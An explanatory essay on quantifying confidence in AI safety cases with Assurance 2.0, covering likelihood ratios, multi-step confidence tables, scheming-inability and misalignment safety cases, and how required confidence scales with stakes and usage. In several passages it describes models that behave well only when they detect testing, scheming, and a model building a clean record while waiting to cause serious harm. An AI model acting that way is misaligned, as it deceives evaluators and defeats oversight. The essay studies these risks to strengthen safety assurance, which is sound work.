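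When choosing what evidence to collect next, a team should look for a result that would be surprising if the safety claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby express this with Bayes' rule. If a team already has evidence E₁, new evidence E₂ multiplies its confidence in a claim by

P(E₂ if the claim is true, given E₁) / P(E₂, given E₁)

After 10,000 clean tests, another clean result is almost certain whether or not the model is safe, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Good behaviour after researchers suppress the model's awareness of being tested is stronger evidence of safety, because a model that had been behaving well only for the test would be more likely to misbehave. This is one way a very partial explanation can provide evidence that more behavioural testing cannot.

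### AI safety cases in practice

Few published AI safety cases come close to this standard. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, a 2025 paper by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, used Assurance 2.0 on an AI example. Bloomfield and Rushby rework part of it, a claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim depends on three steps:

| Step | Confidence |
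|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of cyber attack within a day | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within a day | 56% |

All three steps have to succeed, and each estimate assumes that the earlier steps worked, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the estimates and get about 22%. By their own rules, they probably should not have calculated probabilities for an argument with a 48% step. But the estimates are still useful for deciding which step to improve. Raising detection to 90% would bring the total to 41%, while making the second step perfect would bring it only to 27%.

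Outside reviewers found gaps in Google DeepMind's scheming inability case, including unanswered defeaters. In Assurance 2.0, an unanswered defeater leaves the main claim unsupported. The model may well be unable to scheme, but a percentage attached to that claim would mean very little until those defeaters are answered.

If Anthropic's first misalignment safety case, which Bowman described, were written in Assurance 2.0, it would need a side-claim that its nine pathways to catastrophic harm represent all the important ones. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence in the combined claims by confidence in the side-claim, so 90% confidence in the claims about the nine pathways and 85% confidence that the list is representative would give 76.5% overall. An unidentified mechanism could create a pathway that is not on the list, so the unexplained part of the model weakens the side-claim as well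 as the arguments about individual pathways.

Internal evidence has so far had a supporting role in Anthropic's assessments. None of the four arguments in the company's August 2026 risk report depends on a near-complete explanation of a model. Interpretability fits most naturally into the fourth, the assessment of the models' alignment, where earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 used it to check whether those models were aware of being tested. The four arguments are probably not independent. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, the alignment assessment would be weaker, and so would the reassurance from earlier models that passed similar tests.

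Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases that rely on late testing. Interpretability doesn't automatically answer this criticism, because an audit of a finished model's internals also looks for problems late. Interpretability would address the criticism better if developers examined the model's mechanisms throughout training and changed the training when they found something dangerous.

### How confidence should vary with the stakes

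The guidelines for aircraft software have five levels, with stricter requirements for software whose failure would do more harm. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly require a sound argument at every level but accept less evidence, or less rigorous evidence, when the risk is lower. A tool that suggests code for a personal website could reasonably rely on a partial explanation and ordinary tests. The same evidence would be inadequate for a tool that writes code for a hospital or a bank without human review.

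Under the x + y − xy formula, the requirement rises quickly. The table assumes the team aims for a failure rate ten times lower than the one it needs to support.

| Tolerable probability of failure per use | Confidence needed in the tenfold lower rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9991% |

No current explanation of a language model could justify claiming a risk as small as the one in the last row. To support that claim, a developer would need a cap on how bad a failure could be, a second channel, or a limit on what the system can do.

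The length of use matters as well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give a formula for the probability of no failure in n uses:

P(no failure in n uses) = a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ

where a is the confidence that the system has no critical fault, and q is its failure rate if it does have one. If a is 90%, the chance of never seeing a failure is at least 90%, however long people use the system. By comparison, a system known to fail once in 10,000 uses is practically certain to fail during a million uses. For a widely used system, moderate confidence that a hazard is absent can therefore be worth more than certainty that it is uncommon.

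On a single use, the probability of failure is (1 − a)q. A team that could justify 90% confidence that the hazard is absent could tolerate a q ten times higher than a team with no such confidence, so it would need about a tenth as much testing. Partial explanations can raise a, but often only slightly. The weak audit in the previous section lowered the probability of a hazard from 10% to 7.6%, which reduces the estimated failure probability by about a quarter.

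A confidence of 90% is also less reassuring when many systems are certified. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a regulator who certifies ten aircraft types at that level should expect one to have faults. AI developers release new models much more often than manufacturers introduce new aircraft.

Aviation partly avoids this problem by starting small. Regulators need enough confidence for the first few months and the first few aircraft, and a clean record then supports wider use. An AI developer can do the same with a limited release, but only for failures that people will notice and can recover from. A security flaw might go unnoticed for years, and a model that is waiting for an opportunity to cause serious harm could build up an excellent record first. For hazards like these, the developer needs most of the confidence before deployment.
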